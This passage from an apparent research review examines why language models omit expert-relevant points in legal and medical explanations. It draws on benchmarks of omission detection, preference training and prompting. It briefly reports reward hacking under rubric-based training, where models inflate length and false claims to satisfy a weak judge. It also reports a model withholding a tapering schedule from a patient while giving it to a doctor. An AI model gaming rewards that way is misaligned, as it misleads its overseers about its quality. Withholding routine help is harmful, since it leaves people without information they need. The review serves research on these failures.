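Models that asked more questions and wrote longer replies tended to produce better care plans. They also made more medical errors in conversation, including some that could mislead or harm a patient. Zhu and colleagues point out that longer replies contain more claims that could be wrong, but that the pattern doesn't prove length causes errors. If length does cause errors, a model that writes more to avoid leaving something out may replace some omissions with false statements.

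## Why a model leaves out what an expert would include

Omissions can have different causes, but telling a model to write more treats them all alike. Suppose an answer about the altered overtime clause doesn't mention that employees can't waive their right to overtime pay. The model may never have learned that rule, or may be unable to connect it to this clause. It may have learned the rule but be writing for a general reader, because nobody asked for what an expert would want. It may have failed to detect that anything was missing. Or its training may have rewarded the qualities people could see when they rated its answers, and they couldn't see that a rule was missing.

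The remedy depends on the cause. Supplying the statute should help a model that lacks the rule, saying who the reader is should help one that has misjudged its audience, and a checklist should help one that overlooks gaps. If the training is at fault, the developer has to make the lasting fix.

### Missing knowledge

A model includes a rule in an answer only if training made the rule reasonably probable in that context. Federal overtime law comes up constantly on the web, but a notice period in a small town's housing code may come up once or never. A model may also recite a rule when asked but fail to connect it to the facts that trigger it. Roy Choudhury and colleagues favor an explanation of this kind because they think the limit is the models' capacity.

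If they are right, a model that leaves out a rule should also fail when asked about that rule directly, and do better when given the rule.

Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, tested the second prediction with Korean court cases. They used a language model to turn 24,406 civil and administrative judgments into trees of issues. In one case, the beneficiaries of an insurance policy claimed payment for a death. The policy covered only accidents that were sudden, fortuitous and external, so each condition was a separate issue. The tested model received the facts and the claim, and had to predict the court's order and discuss the issues that led to it. It earned 5 points for the right order, up to 2 for covering the issues, and up to 3 for reaching the court's conclusions on them.

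GPT-4.1, the best of 12 models, averaged 5.71 out of 10. EXAONE 3.5, a small Korean model, didn't list the three conditions in the insurance case and then analyzed the case incorrectly. Lee and colleagues attribute such failures to a lack of legal knowledge. When they gave Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, ten statutes and precedents that a search program had found for each case, its score rose by about 0.4 points, and both coverage and correctness improved.

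If a model leaves out an issue because it never learned the relevant statute, adding the statute to the prompt should help. But the statute also indicates which issue to discuss, so it could help even a model that had already learned it.

A comparison of English and Bengali gives mixed evidence that models omit things because of weak knowledge. Models have typically learned from much less Bengali, but *Beyond Omission* (2026) found that the three models it compared omitted no more critical content in Bengali than in English. Two of them, both open-weight models (anyone can download them), did worse in Bengali on broader measures of coverage and success. A count of omissions doesn't capture answers that mention a safeguard but not the condition attached to it, so weak knowledge may produce more half-stated points rather than more missing ones.

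The main problem with this explanation is that models also omit information given in the prompt. In Le's test of Vietnamese statutes, every prompt contained the full article, yet the four models omitted 85 exceptions. They may have failed to identify these exceptions as important.

### Writing for a general reader

Most questions to a chatbot contain little about who is asking. A lawyer asked such a question by a stranger would probably give the main rule and skip the citations and rare exceptions. A model may do the same. If so, the omission reflects a reasonable guess about an unspecified reader, and naming an expert reader, while changing nothing else, should bring the missing points back.

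Gringras came closest to this experiment with 22 pairs of medical scenarios, in which a patient and a doctor ask about the same problem. The questions about running out of alprazolam are one pair. For eight of the pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 checked the answers against a list of actions they should contain. Gringras had marked in advance which actions were likely to conflict with a model's safety training, such as a schedule for reducing a sedative, and which were not, such as a warning against stopping it suddenly. These are the percentages of actions the answers covered, with half credit for partial coverage.

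| Model | Safety-sensitive, patient asks | Safety-sensitive, doctor asks | Other, patient asks | Other, doctor asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.8 | 90.0 | 75.5 | 87.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 72.4 | 90.5 | 83.1 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.3 | 87.1 | 77.9 | 77.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.4 | 54.8 | 34.5 | 36.6 |
| Mistral Large | 79.0 | 87.6 | 83.4 | 79.7 |
| All five | 68.9 | 82.0 | 71.2 | 72.9 |

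Overall, doctors received 13 points more of the safety-sensitive actions than the public did, but under 2 points more of the others, and that smaller difference could easily be chance. If the models had just written less for the public, doctors should have received more of both kinds. Only Claude Opus gave doctors clearly more of both, and it was grading its own answers. The overall pattern suggests a fifth cause, cautious withholding, in which a model has the information but doesn't give it to a reader who might misuse it. Llama 4 covered little for either reader, which looks more like missing knowledge.

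The two versions of each question also differed in tone, wording and at least one clinical detail, and the doctor's version implied that a professional was supervising the patient. When Gemini 3 Flash scored harm from omissions on a scale of 0 to 4, Claude's answers to patients were only 0.06 points worse than its answers to doctors. So the evidence that a model covers more when an expert asks is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reader.

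Models also leave things out when the reader is an expert. The questions in Wu and colleagues' medical study came from doctors, and more than 80% of the potentially severe errors were omissions.

### Failing to notice what is absent

When a language model predicts the next token, a mechanism called attention compares the current position with earlier ones and draws most heavily on those that match. A missing sentence occupies no position, so attention can't pick it out as it can a false one. A model may therefore check everything in a draft and still overlook what isn't there. If so, models should detect additions much better than deletions, and marking where text is missing should help them detect deletions.

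In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could identify what was missing from poems, number sequences and proposed changes to computer code. They removed about a tenth of the lines from each document, gave the model both versions and asked which lines were missing. A short conventional program could do this perfectly. The models were graded by F1, a score that penalizes both misses and false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with an average of 71.2%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 69.6%, both using extra reasoning. GPT-4o scored 42.0%.

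The researchers also ran a test in which they inserted lines from a Harry Potter dataset instead of deleting lines. Three models found the inserted lines in poems with an F1 of nearly 99.5%. When lines were missing from poems, the same three scored 73.5%, 32.8% and 30.2%. In another test, the researchers put a "missing line" marker wherever they had deleted something, which raised Claude's average from 66.9% to 83.3% and GPT-4.1-mini's from 35.5% to 52.1%.

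Fu and colleagues suggest that the marker helps because it gives attention something to match. But the marker would help people too, because it shows where a line is missing, and a reader then only has to find the lines on either side in the original and copy what is between them. A line about Harry Potter in the middle of a poem is also unusually easy to spot. The results show that these models, all from 2025 or earlier, were poor at finding deletions, but they don't establish that attention was the reason.

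Someone explaining a contract also has no complete original to compare with. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied a more realistic task, in which a model judge reads the transcript of a medical consultation and checks the clinical note written from it. They made 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean version and one containing a single planted flaw. They then tested eight judge designs at ranking the clean note higher, where a score of 0.5 is chance. The judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

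Rewording the question, taking votes and automatically optimizing the prompt within the usual format didn't make the judges usable. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one did help. One version flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of clean notes. Another flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, so both still missed most of the notes with omissions. Fox and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, so the difficulty with omissions may be specific to machines.

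#### Recognizing that the law supplied is not enough

In *CALRK-Bench*, Jung, Yoon and Cho (2026) tested whether models can tell when they need more legal provisions to answer a question. They wrote 279 multiple-choice questions based on 22 real requests for legal advice in Korea. Each question came with all the statutory provisions needed to answer it, some of them, or only related provisions that didn't help. The model had to choose which further provision it needed from four options, one of which was always that it needed nothing more. Random guessing would score 25%.

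| Model | All the law needed | Only some of it | None of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 88.5% | 71.7% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 97.3% | 65.1% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low reasoning | 99.3% | 64.8% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63.3% | 68.2% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 32.7% | 75.7% | 74.8% |

GPT-5 and Gemini were nearly perfect when they had all the law, but much worse when they had only part of it. More reasoning made GPT-5 worse at recognizing when it had only part of the law. The two weaker models often requested more law when they already had enough, so not all models tend to overlook gaps.

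Jung and colleagues suggest that a model given part of the law may fill in the rest from its training, then answer that nothing is missing. That would be a mistake on this test, but it might not harm an actual answer, because a model that has learned the absent statute could still explain it. The scores also combine two kinds of error, failing to detect that more law is needed and detecting it but choosing the wrong provision. The researchers deliberately made the wrong provisions plausible.

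#### Filling a gap someone has pointed out

Models do much better when they know that something is missing. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, removed a negotiated term from real contracts, described a situation in which the term would matter, and asked readers to predict what it had provided. Laypeople were right about half the time, which is twice the rate expected from guessing. Experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time, and language models 88%.

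The models were nearly perfect when the term was commercially normal, but only about 60% accurate when it was unusual. That drop fits the idea that models tend toward the typical answer. Even so, they did better on unusual terms than any group of people. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals and a third from the particular contract's wording.

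Some of the low scores on omissions in CLAUSE could therefore come from models not noticing the gap, even where they could have filled it from the rest of the contract. But Arbel and Hoffman's readers also had a scenario that showed why the missing term mattered, which a model reviewing a whole contract doesn't have.

All this evidence concerns models that examine or complete someone else's document. A model writing its own answer doesn't need to detect gaps afterward if it includes every important point as it writes. To show that answers are incomplete because models fail to detect gaps, we would also need to know that the model could have named the missing point and that checking its draft would have led it to do so.

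### Training that rewards what raters can see

After a model has learned to predict text, developers commonly train it on people's preferences. In one standard version:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same question.
2. A rater, who may be a person or another model, chooses the better one.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give the chosen answer a higher score than the rejected one. They repeat this for many pairs.
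4. The first model writes new answers and the reward model scores them. A training program then adjusts the first model so that it becomes more likely to write high-scoring answers.

Another method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and adjusts the first model using the pairs themselves. Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *LexReward*, used both methods for Chinese legal answers. Their reward models follow the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference between two scores into the probability that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B:

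> probability of preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(score of A − score of B)</sup>)

Suppose 70% of lay raters prefer the short explanation of the overtime clause to the full one, because it is easier to read and they don't know what it lacks. To match that preference, the reward model has to score the short explanation ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85 points, higher. If one rater in ten is a labor lawyer who always chooses the full explanation, raters still choose the short one in 63% of comparisons, and it scores about 0.53 points higher. More than two in seven raters would have to be lawyers for the full explanation to score higher.

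An awkward sentence is much easier to penalize than an omission. Any fluent rater can see the awkward sentence, and training can make its words less probable. A missing point has no words to adjust, so training can encourage the model to include it only if another answer contains it and scores better. If none of the model's answers mentions that employees can't waive overtime, the model can't learn to mention it from raters' choices. Even an expert who rejects an answer because of an omission records only a preference, not what was missing.

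#### How readers respond to fluent text

This explanation depends on readers noticing bad prose more easily than missing substance. Some evidence for this comes from machine translation. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) describes a study by Martindale and Carpuat in which users reacted strongly to translations that weren't fluent, but much less to fluent ones that didn't fully convey the original. Readers of a translation often can't check it against the original, much as a layperson can't check a legal explanation against the law.

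*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) examines whether good explanations help readers make decisions. A program predicted a French household's weekly electricity use, and language models explained the predictions in prose. In an earlier study, such explanations had scored 4.0 to 4.8 out of 5 for qualities such as coherence and comprehensibility. In the new study's first experiment, readers estimated how far off each prediction was. They were right 41.7% of the time when they had the underlying data and 39.2% when they also had the explanation.

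Across five tasks, the explanations didn't improve accuracy, though the researchers report that the explanations made readers more confident. A control experiment indicated that text raised confidence regardless of its content. Explanations also made readers worse at flagging predictions that were unreliable because the inputs were unusual.

However, the readers were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, standing in for people. The first task was also too hard to be a good test of usefulness. Of the 60 predictions, 29 belonged in a single category out of four, so a reader who always chose that category would have been right 48% of the time, more often than the models were under any condition. In that experiment, adding an explanation to the full data didn't increase confidence by a statistically significant amount. Lukassen and colleagues do cite research on human users, including work by Shymanski and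 others in which people found empty explanations as satisfying as useful ones.

#### Learning to sound like an expert

Developers can also train a model to imitate good answers, without comparing pairs of answers. This could teach it how experts write without teaching it everything they include. Cai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, this way. Its score on a test of legal style rose from 3.08 to 7.32 out of 10, but its average on a set of legal tasks, such as identifying the right charge or calculating a sum, rose only from 57.8% to 60.6%. On a test of reasoning about civil wrongs, its score for the legal basis of the judgment fell from 42.1 to 39.4.

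Style and substance were scored on different scales, so we can't compare the sizes of these gains directly. The style test also gives higher scores to text that resembles court documents, which is what a model learns to produce by imitation. Some aspects of substance improved a lot, including the analysis of cases, which rose from 35.0% to 49.2%. Still, the results show that a model can learn to sound far more like a court without citing the law any better.

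Raters don't always prefer brevity, which is a problem for the idea that they cause omissions. For example, researchers have found that model judges tend to favor longer answers. Training on such preferences should encourage models to say more, although the extra text might be padding. The idea therefore works only if raters reward visible effort but not the particular points an expert would look for.

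### Whether training on rubrics raises coverage

If models omit points because the reward doesn't depend on them, rewarding those points should help. A rubric makes this possible by letting a grader check for omissions. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) includes instructions for writing medical rubrics that sort criteria into essential, important and optional, and also list pitfalls, which can begin with "Does not mention."

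In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and scientific questions. Each question had a machine-written list of weighted criteria. A model judge checked which criteria the answer met, and the reward was those criteria's share of the total weight, much like a weighted completeness score. About 90% of the weight was for including something, and only about 9% was for being correct or avoiding something undesirable.

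The training did raise coverage. In the medical run with a strong judge, answers met 42.5% of the criteria for inclusion, up from 27.6%. Three newer models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then compared answers from before and after training without seeing the rubrics. The scores changed as follows on a 7-point scale:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
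| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The three judges preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers for 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model had learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Its score also rose on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by doctors, but the comparison without rubrics again showed that its answers were more complete but worse overall.

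Training with a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, was less successful. By the end of the medical run, the three newer models unanimously rejected 65% of the points that GPT-4o-mini newly credited, up from 39% near the start. Its most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. Training with a judge that overlooks omissions can therefore teach a model to leave things out.

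Training a model on a rubric can also lower coverage. When Lee and colleagues used their 10-point score to train Gemma 3 4B, the model became better at predicting orders and deciding issues but covered fewer issues. The scoring helps explain why. In a case with four issues, raising one earns 0.5 points and deciding it correctly earns another 0.75, but predicting the right order earns 5. If the model has an even chance of deciding an issue correctly, raising it earns an average of 0.875 points. Raising it therefore lowers the expected total if doing so reduces the chance of predicting the right order by more than 17.5 percentage points. Lee and colleagues similarly suggest that the model learned to stick to straightforward issues and avoid subtle ones that might mislead it.

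Together, these experiments are good evidence that rewards affect coverage. They don't show that ordinary preference training caused the gap between clarity and completeness. To test that, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after preference training, but Mahmoud's team started with a model already trained to follow instructions.

Their result does suggest that missing knowledge isn't the whole explanation. During training, the model received scores but never saw the rubrics, so it could only learn to include points it could already write. But some of the added points may have been lucky guesses, since false claims also increased. The trained model also still failed more than half of the criteria for inclusion, perhaps because it lacked the knowledge.

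*ClinAlign* (2026) provides similar evidence. Training on rubrics that doctors had checked raised HealthBench scores more than training on unchecked drafts, but a separate measure of medical reasoning changed little. Models also did better on the hardest HealthBench conversations when they could consult rubric guidance while answering, even without extra training. The guidance may have prompted them to use what they had already learned, though it may also have given them new information.

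More complete answers need not be much longer. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) reports almost no correlation between an answer's length and its HealthBench score (at most 0.08 in either direction). Mahmoud and colleagues found that longer answers met more of the criteria for what to include, but a full HealthBench score also deducts points for errors and other faults, which could cancel out that advantage.

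### An experiment to separate the causes

To find out why a model left out a particular point, researchers could ask the same question again, changing one thing at a time. Each test would need a new conversation, because asking about the point would remind the model of it. Researchers might run the following tests on an answer that left out the rule on waiving overtime.

| Test | If the model gives the rule | If it doesn't |
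|---|---|---|
| Ask directly whether employees can waive overtime | It had the knowledge | It probably lacked the knowledge |
| Include the rule in the prompt and ask for the explanation again | It lacked either the knowledge or a reminder | It didn't connect the rule to the question or treat it as important |
| Show it the answer and ask what is missing | It can find the gap when told to look | If it passed the direct question, it failed to notice the gap |
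| Say that the reader is a labor lawyer | It had been writing for a general reader or withholding the rule | Its assumption about the reader wasn't the main cause |

The third test also needs some complete answers, since a model might claim that something is missing every time. In CALRK-Bench, when Qwen3 30B Instruct needed no more law, it said so in only a third of cases. The fourth test should keep the facts and wording the same and score risky and harmless information separately, to help distinguish a model that is withholding information from one that is writing for a general reader.

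None of these tests can isolate the effect of training, because training may have produced the other causes. If raters like short, simple answers, for example, a model will learn to write for a general reader. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same pairs of answers, using laypeople's choices for one and experts' choices for the other, then compare how much each copy leaves out. An easier first step would be to show both groups an answer with and without the missing point and see how often each group chooses the more complete version.

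Researchers have done parts of this. Gringras changed the reader, along with several other things. Claude Opus gave the psychiatrist a schedule for reducing alprazolam but refused to give the patient one, so missing knowledge can't explain the refusal. Supplying relevant law helped in Lee and colleagues' study, but Le supplied whole statutes and still found omissions. Fox and colleagues asked models to find what was missing from clinical notes, not from the models' own explanations. Mahmoud's and Lee's teams changed what was rewarded, but not who chose between the answers. Since these studies used different models and tasks, we can't combine their results to estimate how many omissions each cause accounts for.

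## Whether a worked example in the prompt helps

Including a worked example in the prompt barely improved the models' explanations of contract flaws. Roy Choudhury and colleagues treat this as their main evidence that the explanations are incomplete because the models' capacity for legal reasoning is limited. But the explanation in the example is a single sentence, so it could hardly have taught a model to write fuller ones.

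### How the scores changed

The researchers ran the CLAUSE test with a zero-shot prompt and with a one-shot prompt, which includes a worked example. The table shows how much average completeness, scored from 0 to 5, changed with the example.

| Tested model | Judge | CUAD | ContractNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | −0.1 | +0.2 |
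| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.2 | +0.1 |

Each figure is the difference between two rounded averages, so it could be off by up to 0.1. The gap between clarity and completeness never widened, and it narrowed by at most 0.3 points. Some of the narrowing came from lower clarity. When Gemini judged Gemini 2.0 Flash's explanations of CUAD flaws, the gap shrank from 2.6 to 2.3 because clarity fell by 0.2 and completeness rose by 0.1.

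The example helped more with citations. On ContractNLI, with GPT-4o as the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of citing the expected law rose from 7.4% to 10.8%, and Llama's from 6.3% to 8.9%. On CUAD, neither model gained more than 1.3 percentage points. The example for conflicts with the law includes a statute, which may have encouraged the models to cite one.

### Two problems in the published tables

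The apparent copying error in the published averages affects this comparison. For every model except Llama, the one-shot CUAD numbers are the same as the zero-shot ContractNLI numbers, and we don't know which set they belong to. The breakdown by type of flaw contains the same duplication, so we can't recover the missing numbers by recalculating the averages from it.

If the duplicated numbers belong to CUAD, the three models' ContractNLI changes are meaningless and their CUAD changes average about +0.15. If the numbers belong to ContractNLI, the CUAD changes are meaningless and the ContractNLI changes average only +0.02. Llama's four changes are unaffected by the duplication and average +0.2. The example therefore had a small effect in either case, but may not have helped the other three models at all.

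The second problem concerns finding flaws. Roy Choudhury and colleagues write that the example lowered the share of flaws the models missed and raised the share of false alarms (findings that matched no planted flaw). Their table mostly shows the reverse. These are the averages across the ten kinds of flaw in CUAD.

| Tested model | Missed, zero-shot | Missed, one-shot | False alarms, zero-shot | False alarms, one-shot |
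|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 81% | 80% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 57% | 58% | 61% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53% | 58% | 80% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 68% | 82% | 79% |

In the table, GPT-4o-mini missed more flaws of every kind in both collections when given the example. The column labels may be swapped, since reversing them would make the table fit the text much better. But the researchers use the printed labels when they quote figures from the table elsewhere. Those labels also fit the example, whose sample answer lists only one flaw. A model that imitated it would report fewer flaws, and so miss more and raise fewer false alarms.

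If the labels are right, they also affect how we read the completeness scores, which appear to cover only the flaws a model found. GPT-4o-mini's average could have risen from 2.0 to 2.3 just because it stopped finding some flaws that it had explained badly. This probably isn't the whole reason, because the explanations that dropped out would have had to average only about 0.3 out of 5 to cause the rise by themselves.

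### From small gains to limited capacity

Roy Choudhury and colleagues conclude that what mainly holds the explanations back is the models' "intrinsic legal reasoning capacity," and that the wording of the prompt matters less. Their argument seems to have three premises:

1. The worked example barely improved the explanations.
2. If a better prompt could make the explanations much more complete, this example would have done so.
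3. If no prompt can make them much more complete, the cause is limited legal reasoning.

The first premise holds up despite the problems in the tables.

The second is the weakest. The researchers tried only one example for each kind of conflict, and both examples show an ambiguity, although the models had to find five types of flaw. The example for conflicts with the law is the good-faith clause. Its explanation says in about 20 words that a mere "attempt" downgrades a statutory duty and conflicts with a section of the California Commercial Code. It doesn't say which contracts that code governs, whether the parties may agree to a lower standard, or what they risk if they do.

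We can roughly grade that sentence against the kinds of points on the lawyer's list for the overtime clause. It covers two of the six (how the duty changed and which law the change conflicts with), for a score of 1.7 out of 5. The tested models averaged between 1.4 and 2.6 for completeness, so a model that imitated the example perfectly might have scored no higher than before.

The same prompt contains a longer, three-sentence explanation of the flaw as background to the example, which mentions that good faith requires honesty and fair dealing. The model answer leaves out that requirement, so the example demonstrates how to shorten an explanation.

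The written instructions didn't make up for this. Both prompts call for "clear detailed reasoning," but neither lists the points the judges would look for. The zero-shot prompt also includes a template that repeats the request for a detailed reason. The one-shot prompt has the example instead of the template, so the request for detail appears only once.

The third premise is doubtful too. Some CLAUSE references describe conflicts that a model couldn't reconstruct from the altered contract, and some explanations may have been graded against the wrong flaw. Either problem would keep scores low under any prompt, however well the model reasons.

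A defender of the argument could reply that a capable model should supply the legal context anyway. The prompt tells it to act as a senior US attorney, and a good attorney wouldn't need an example to know that the consequences of a flaw matter. Completeness was also low with the zero-shot prompt, which had no short example to imitate. Adding the example mostly left completeness the same or raised it slightly, whereas we would expect it to fall if the models had copied the example's brevity.

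This reply shows that the short example didn't cause the gap, but not that limited reasoning did. An attorney who didn't know the reader might also write one line per problem, expecting a colleague to ask about the ones that matter. The researchers needed the one-shot test to rule out the prompt as a cause, which an incomplete example couldn't do.

### What models learn from examples

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) found that replacing the correct answers in a prompt's examples with random ones barely lowered the scores of 12 models, including GPT-3, on classification and multiple-choice tasks. If the examples had been contract clauses marked "lawful" or "unlawful," the models would probably have done almost as well with the marks assigned at random. The examples helped by showing the models the possible answers, the kind of text in the questions and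 the format.

Those models are now very old, but in later experiments, too, examples mainly taught format. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), strong open models did well on math problems without worked solutions in the prompt, and adding some mostly made their answers follow the expected format. In *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026), which tested models that process speech, a single example raised the share of Phi-4-Multimodal's answers in the right format from 60% to 99% on one group of tasks. The examples didn't teach the models how to do the tasks.

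Models can also pick up length patterns from examples in the prompt. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, gave small models 16 examples in which one category contained only short texts and the other only long ones. The models then did worse on texts whose length didn't match the examples for their category. The study varied the length of the inputs rather than the answers, and the effect generally took about eight examples to appear, so it is only indirect evidence of how a single short explanation would affect a model.

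*LittleLearner* (2026) provides more direct evidence from school math. The researchers gave a small model the same example questions with different styles of answer.

| Examples in the prompt | Average length of the model's answers | Correct, up to fifth grade | Correct, beyond fifth grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 352 characters | 34.0% | 6.0% |
| Solutions in full sentences | 374 characters | 36.8% | 5.9% |
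| Final answers only | 41 characters | 9.2% | 0.2% |

For problems up to fifth grade, the model had some ability but showed little of it when given the shortest examples. For harder problems, none of the styles helped, as we would expect if the model lacked the ability. The researchers could tell these situations apart because they tried several styles, whereas CLAUSE tried only one. Math problems differ from legal explanations, though, because a model often needs to write out the steps to reach the right answer.

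### Fuller examples in expert work

*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) provides the best test of full-length legal examples. Three models answered 21 essay questions, first without examples and then with past questions and complete sample answers in the prompt. Law faculty graded the answers out of 100, and a law graduate checked whether each statute or precedent they cited was real.

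| Tested model | Score, no examples | Score, sample answers | Genuine references, no examples | Genuine references, sample answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 22.3 | 30.4 | 123 | 248 |
| GPT-4o | 16.2 | 16.8 | 91 | 123 |
| o3 | 29.8 | 29.4 | 445 | 397 |

Claude 3 Opus made twice as many genuine references to the law when it had sample answers to imitate. This suggests that it had learned much of that law but hadn't been using it, although it may have copied some references from the samples. Its false references also rose, from 21 to 53. More than half of its gain in score came from constitutional law, where one expert graded three answers for each prompt.

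The other two models' scores hardly changed, so full examples aren't a general remedy. The experts' comments suggest this is because sample answers mainly improved format. The experts complained about format in 28% of the answers they commented on when the prompt had no examples, and in 6% when it had sample answers. Complaints that an answer applied the law poorly to the facts fell only from 36% to 31%. The scores combine issue identification, analysis, structure and clarity, so they don't measure completeness separately.

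Examples seem to help more when they show which items to include. In *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models* (2025), models extracted information from legal texts into set fields. A single worked example raised DeepSeek-R1's completeness from 70% to 78%, but its accuracy by only one point. Most of the other models also became more complete but not more accurate, though the completeness of Cleverlaw, a legal model, fell from 78% to 65%.

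The medical results are mixed. In *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (2025), a clinician rated three hospital discharge summaries from each model. Adding one worked example to the prompt raised GPT-4's completeness rating from 2 to 3 on all three, but critical details could still be missing. In *Large Language Models in Summarizing Radiology Report Impressions for Lung Cancer*, examples made the summaries more concise but not more complete. Radiologists' own impressions are usually brief, so the models may have copied the examples' brevity. Three examples weren't reliably better than one.

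Adding more material to the prompt can reduce accuracy. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) describes settings in which examples were already less effective than asking for step-by-step reasoning. Replacing random examples with ones retrieved from the training data, which made the prompt longer, cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. Using fewer retrieved examples, so that the prompt did not exceed its original length, restored accuracy. In *The ROI of Small Examples* (2026), short examples were usually the best use of limited prompt space, but mostly for questions that a model answers by copying a short passage.

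*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that longer worked solutions generally raised math scores for base models, which haven't yet been trained to follow instructions. On harder problems, examples could limit how long a model reasoned, so the developers left them out. The best length therefore seems to depend on the task and the model, and results from math or short answers may not apply to legal explanations.

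### A test of short and full examples

A better test would vary the example and the instructions separately. Researchers could start with 100 contract flaws that lawyers have checked, and give each model the original and altered wording so that it always explains the same flaws. They would state who the reader is, then use four prompts:

- a short example
- a full example
- a short example and a list of required points
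- a full example and the same list

The short example could be CLAUSE's sentence about good faith. The full one would explain the same flaw and add whom the law covers, whether the parties can waive it and the penalty for violating it. The list would name these kinds of points without giving the answers. For the overtime clause, it might include whether employees can waive the right, but not the fact that they can't. A fifth prompt, with neither an example nor a list, would be the baseline.

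Suppose the average completeness scores were as follows.

| | No list | List of required points |
|---|---|---|
| Short example | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Full example | 2.9 | 3.3 |

The full example adds 0.9 points without the list but only 0.2 with it. This would suggest that the example helps mainly by showing what kinds of points to include, and that a list can do this just as well. It would also show that the models could supply much of the missing content, contrary to the capacity argument. If all four scores stayed near 2.0, and the models also failed direct questions about the missing points, the capacity argument would be much stronger.

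With 100 flaws, the test could detect fairly small effects. If the change in score between two prompts has a standard deviation of 1 point across flaws, the average change has a standard error of 1 ÷ √100, or 0.1 points. The test would then usually distinguish a real difference of 0.3 points from chance.

The researchers would need several examples about different laws, in case one was unusually helpful. They should also include a long example padded with irrelevant detail, to check whether length alone makes the difference. They would also have to score clarity and count false statements, because a full example might lead a model to write more without getting more right.

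## Whether expert instructions or source material help

A worked example barely helped in CLAUSE, but a model has to infer from an example which points matter, whereas an expert's instructions can list them. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 an expert's instructions for analyzing cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model's explanations became more comprehensive, but it got no better at predicting how the Court had ruled.

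### Three prompts for the same cases

The Court decides whether states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 10 of the Convention protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to receive information, but allows some restrictions. To decide whether a restriction is allowed, the Court asks four questions:

1. Did the state interfere with the applicant's freedom of expression?
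2. Did the interference have a basis in the country's law?
3. Did it pursue one of the aims listed in Article 10, such as national security or preventing crime?
4. Was it "necessary in a democratic society"? This depends on whether there was a pressing social need, whether a milder measure would have been enough and whether the authorities gave relevant and sufficient reasons.

If there was no interference, there is no violation. If there was, a "no" to any later question means the state violated Article 10.

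The researchers collected 30 judgments published from April 2025 onward. For each case, GPT-5.4 received the facts and national law as the judgment presents them, about 5,000 words on average, and a list of the earlier cases the Court had cited. It had to write an assessment of up to 1,000 words and predict whether the Court had found a violation.

The plain prompt asked for an assessment under the Court's standards but didn't mention the four steps. The expert prompt set out the steps and asked for a titled paragraph on each. In the third version, GPT-5.4 read the Court's official guide to Article 10, wrote its own list of steps, and applied them.

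Three senior law students rated the answers for 22 of the cases, two answers at a time, using the Court's reasoning as a reference. They recorded whether each step was present and rated its comprehensiveness from 1 to 5, or 0 if missing. They also rated how free each answer was of irrelevant material. Three language models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, also judged answers using the same criteria.

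| | Plain prompt | Expert's steps | Steps from the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps present, students | 96% | 100% | 99% |
| Steps present, model judges | 92% | 100% | 99% |
| Comprehensiveness, students | 3.95 | 4.45 | 4.22 |
| Comprehensiveness, model judges | 3.61 | 4.13 | 4.00 |
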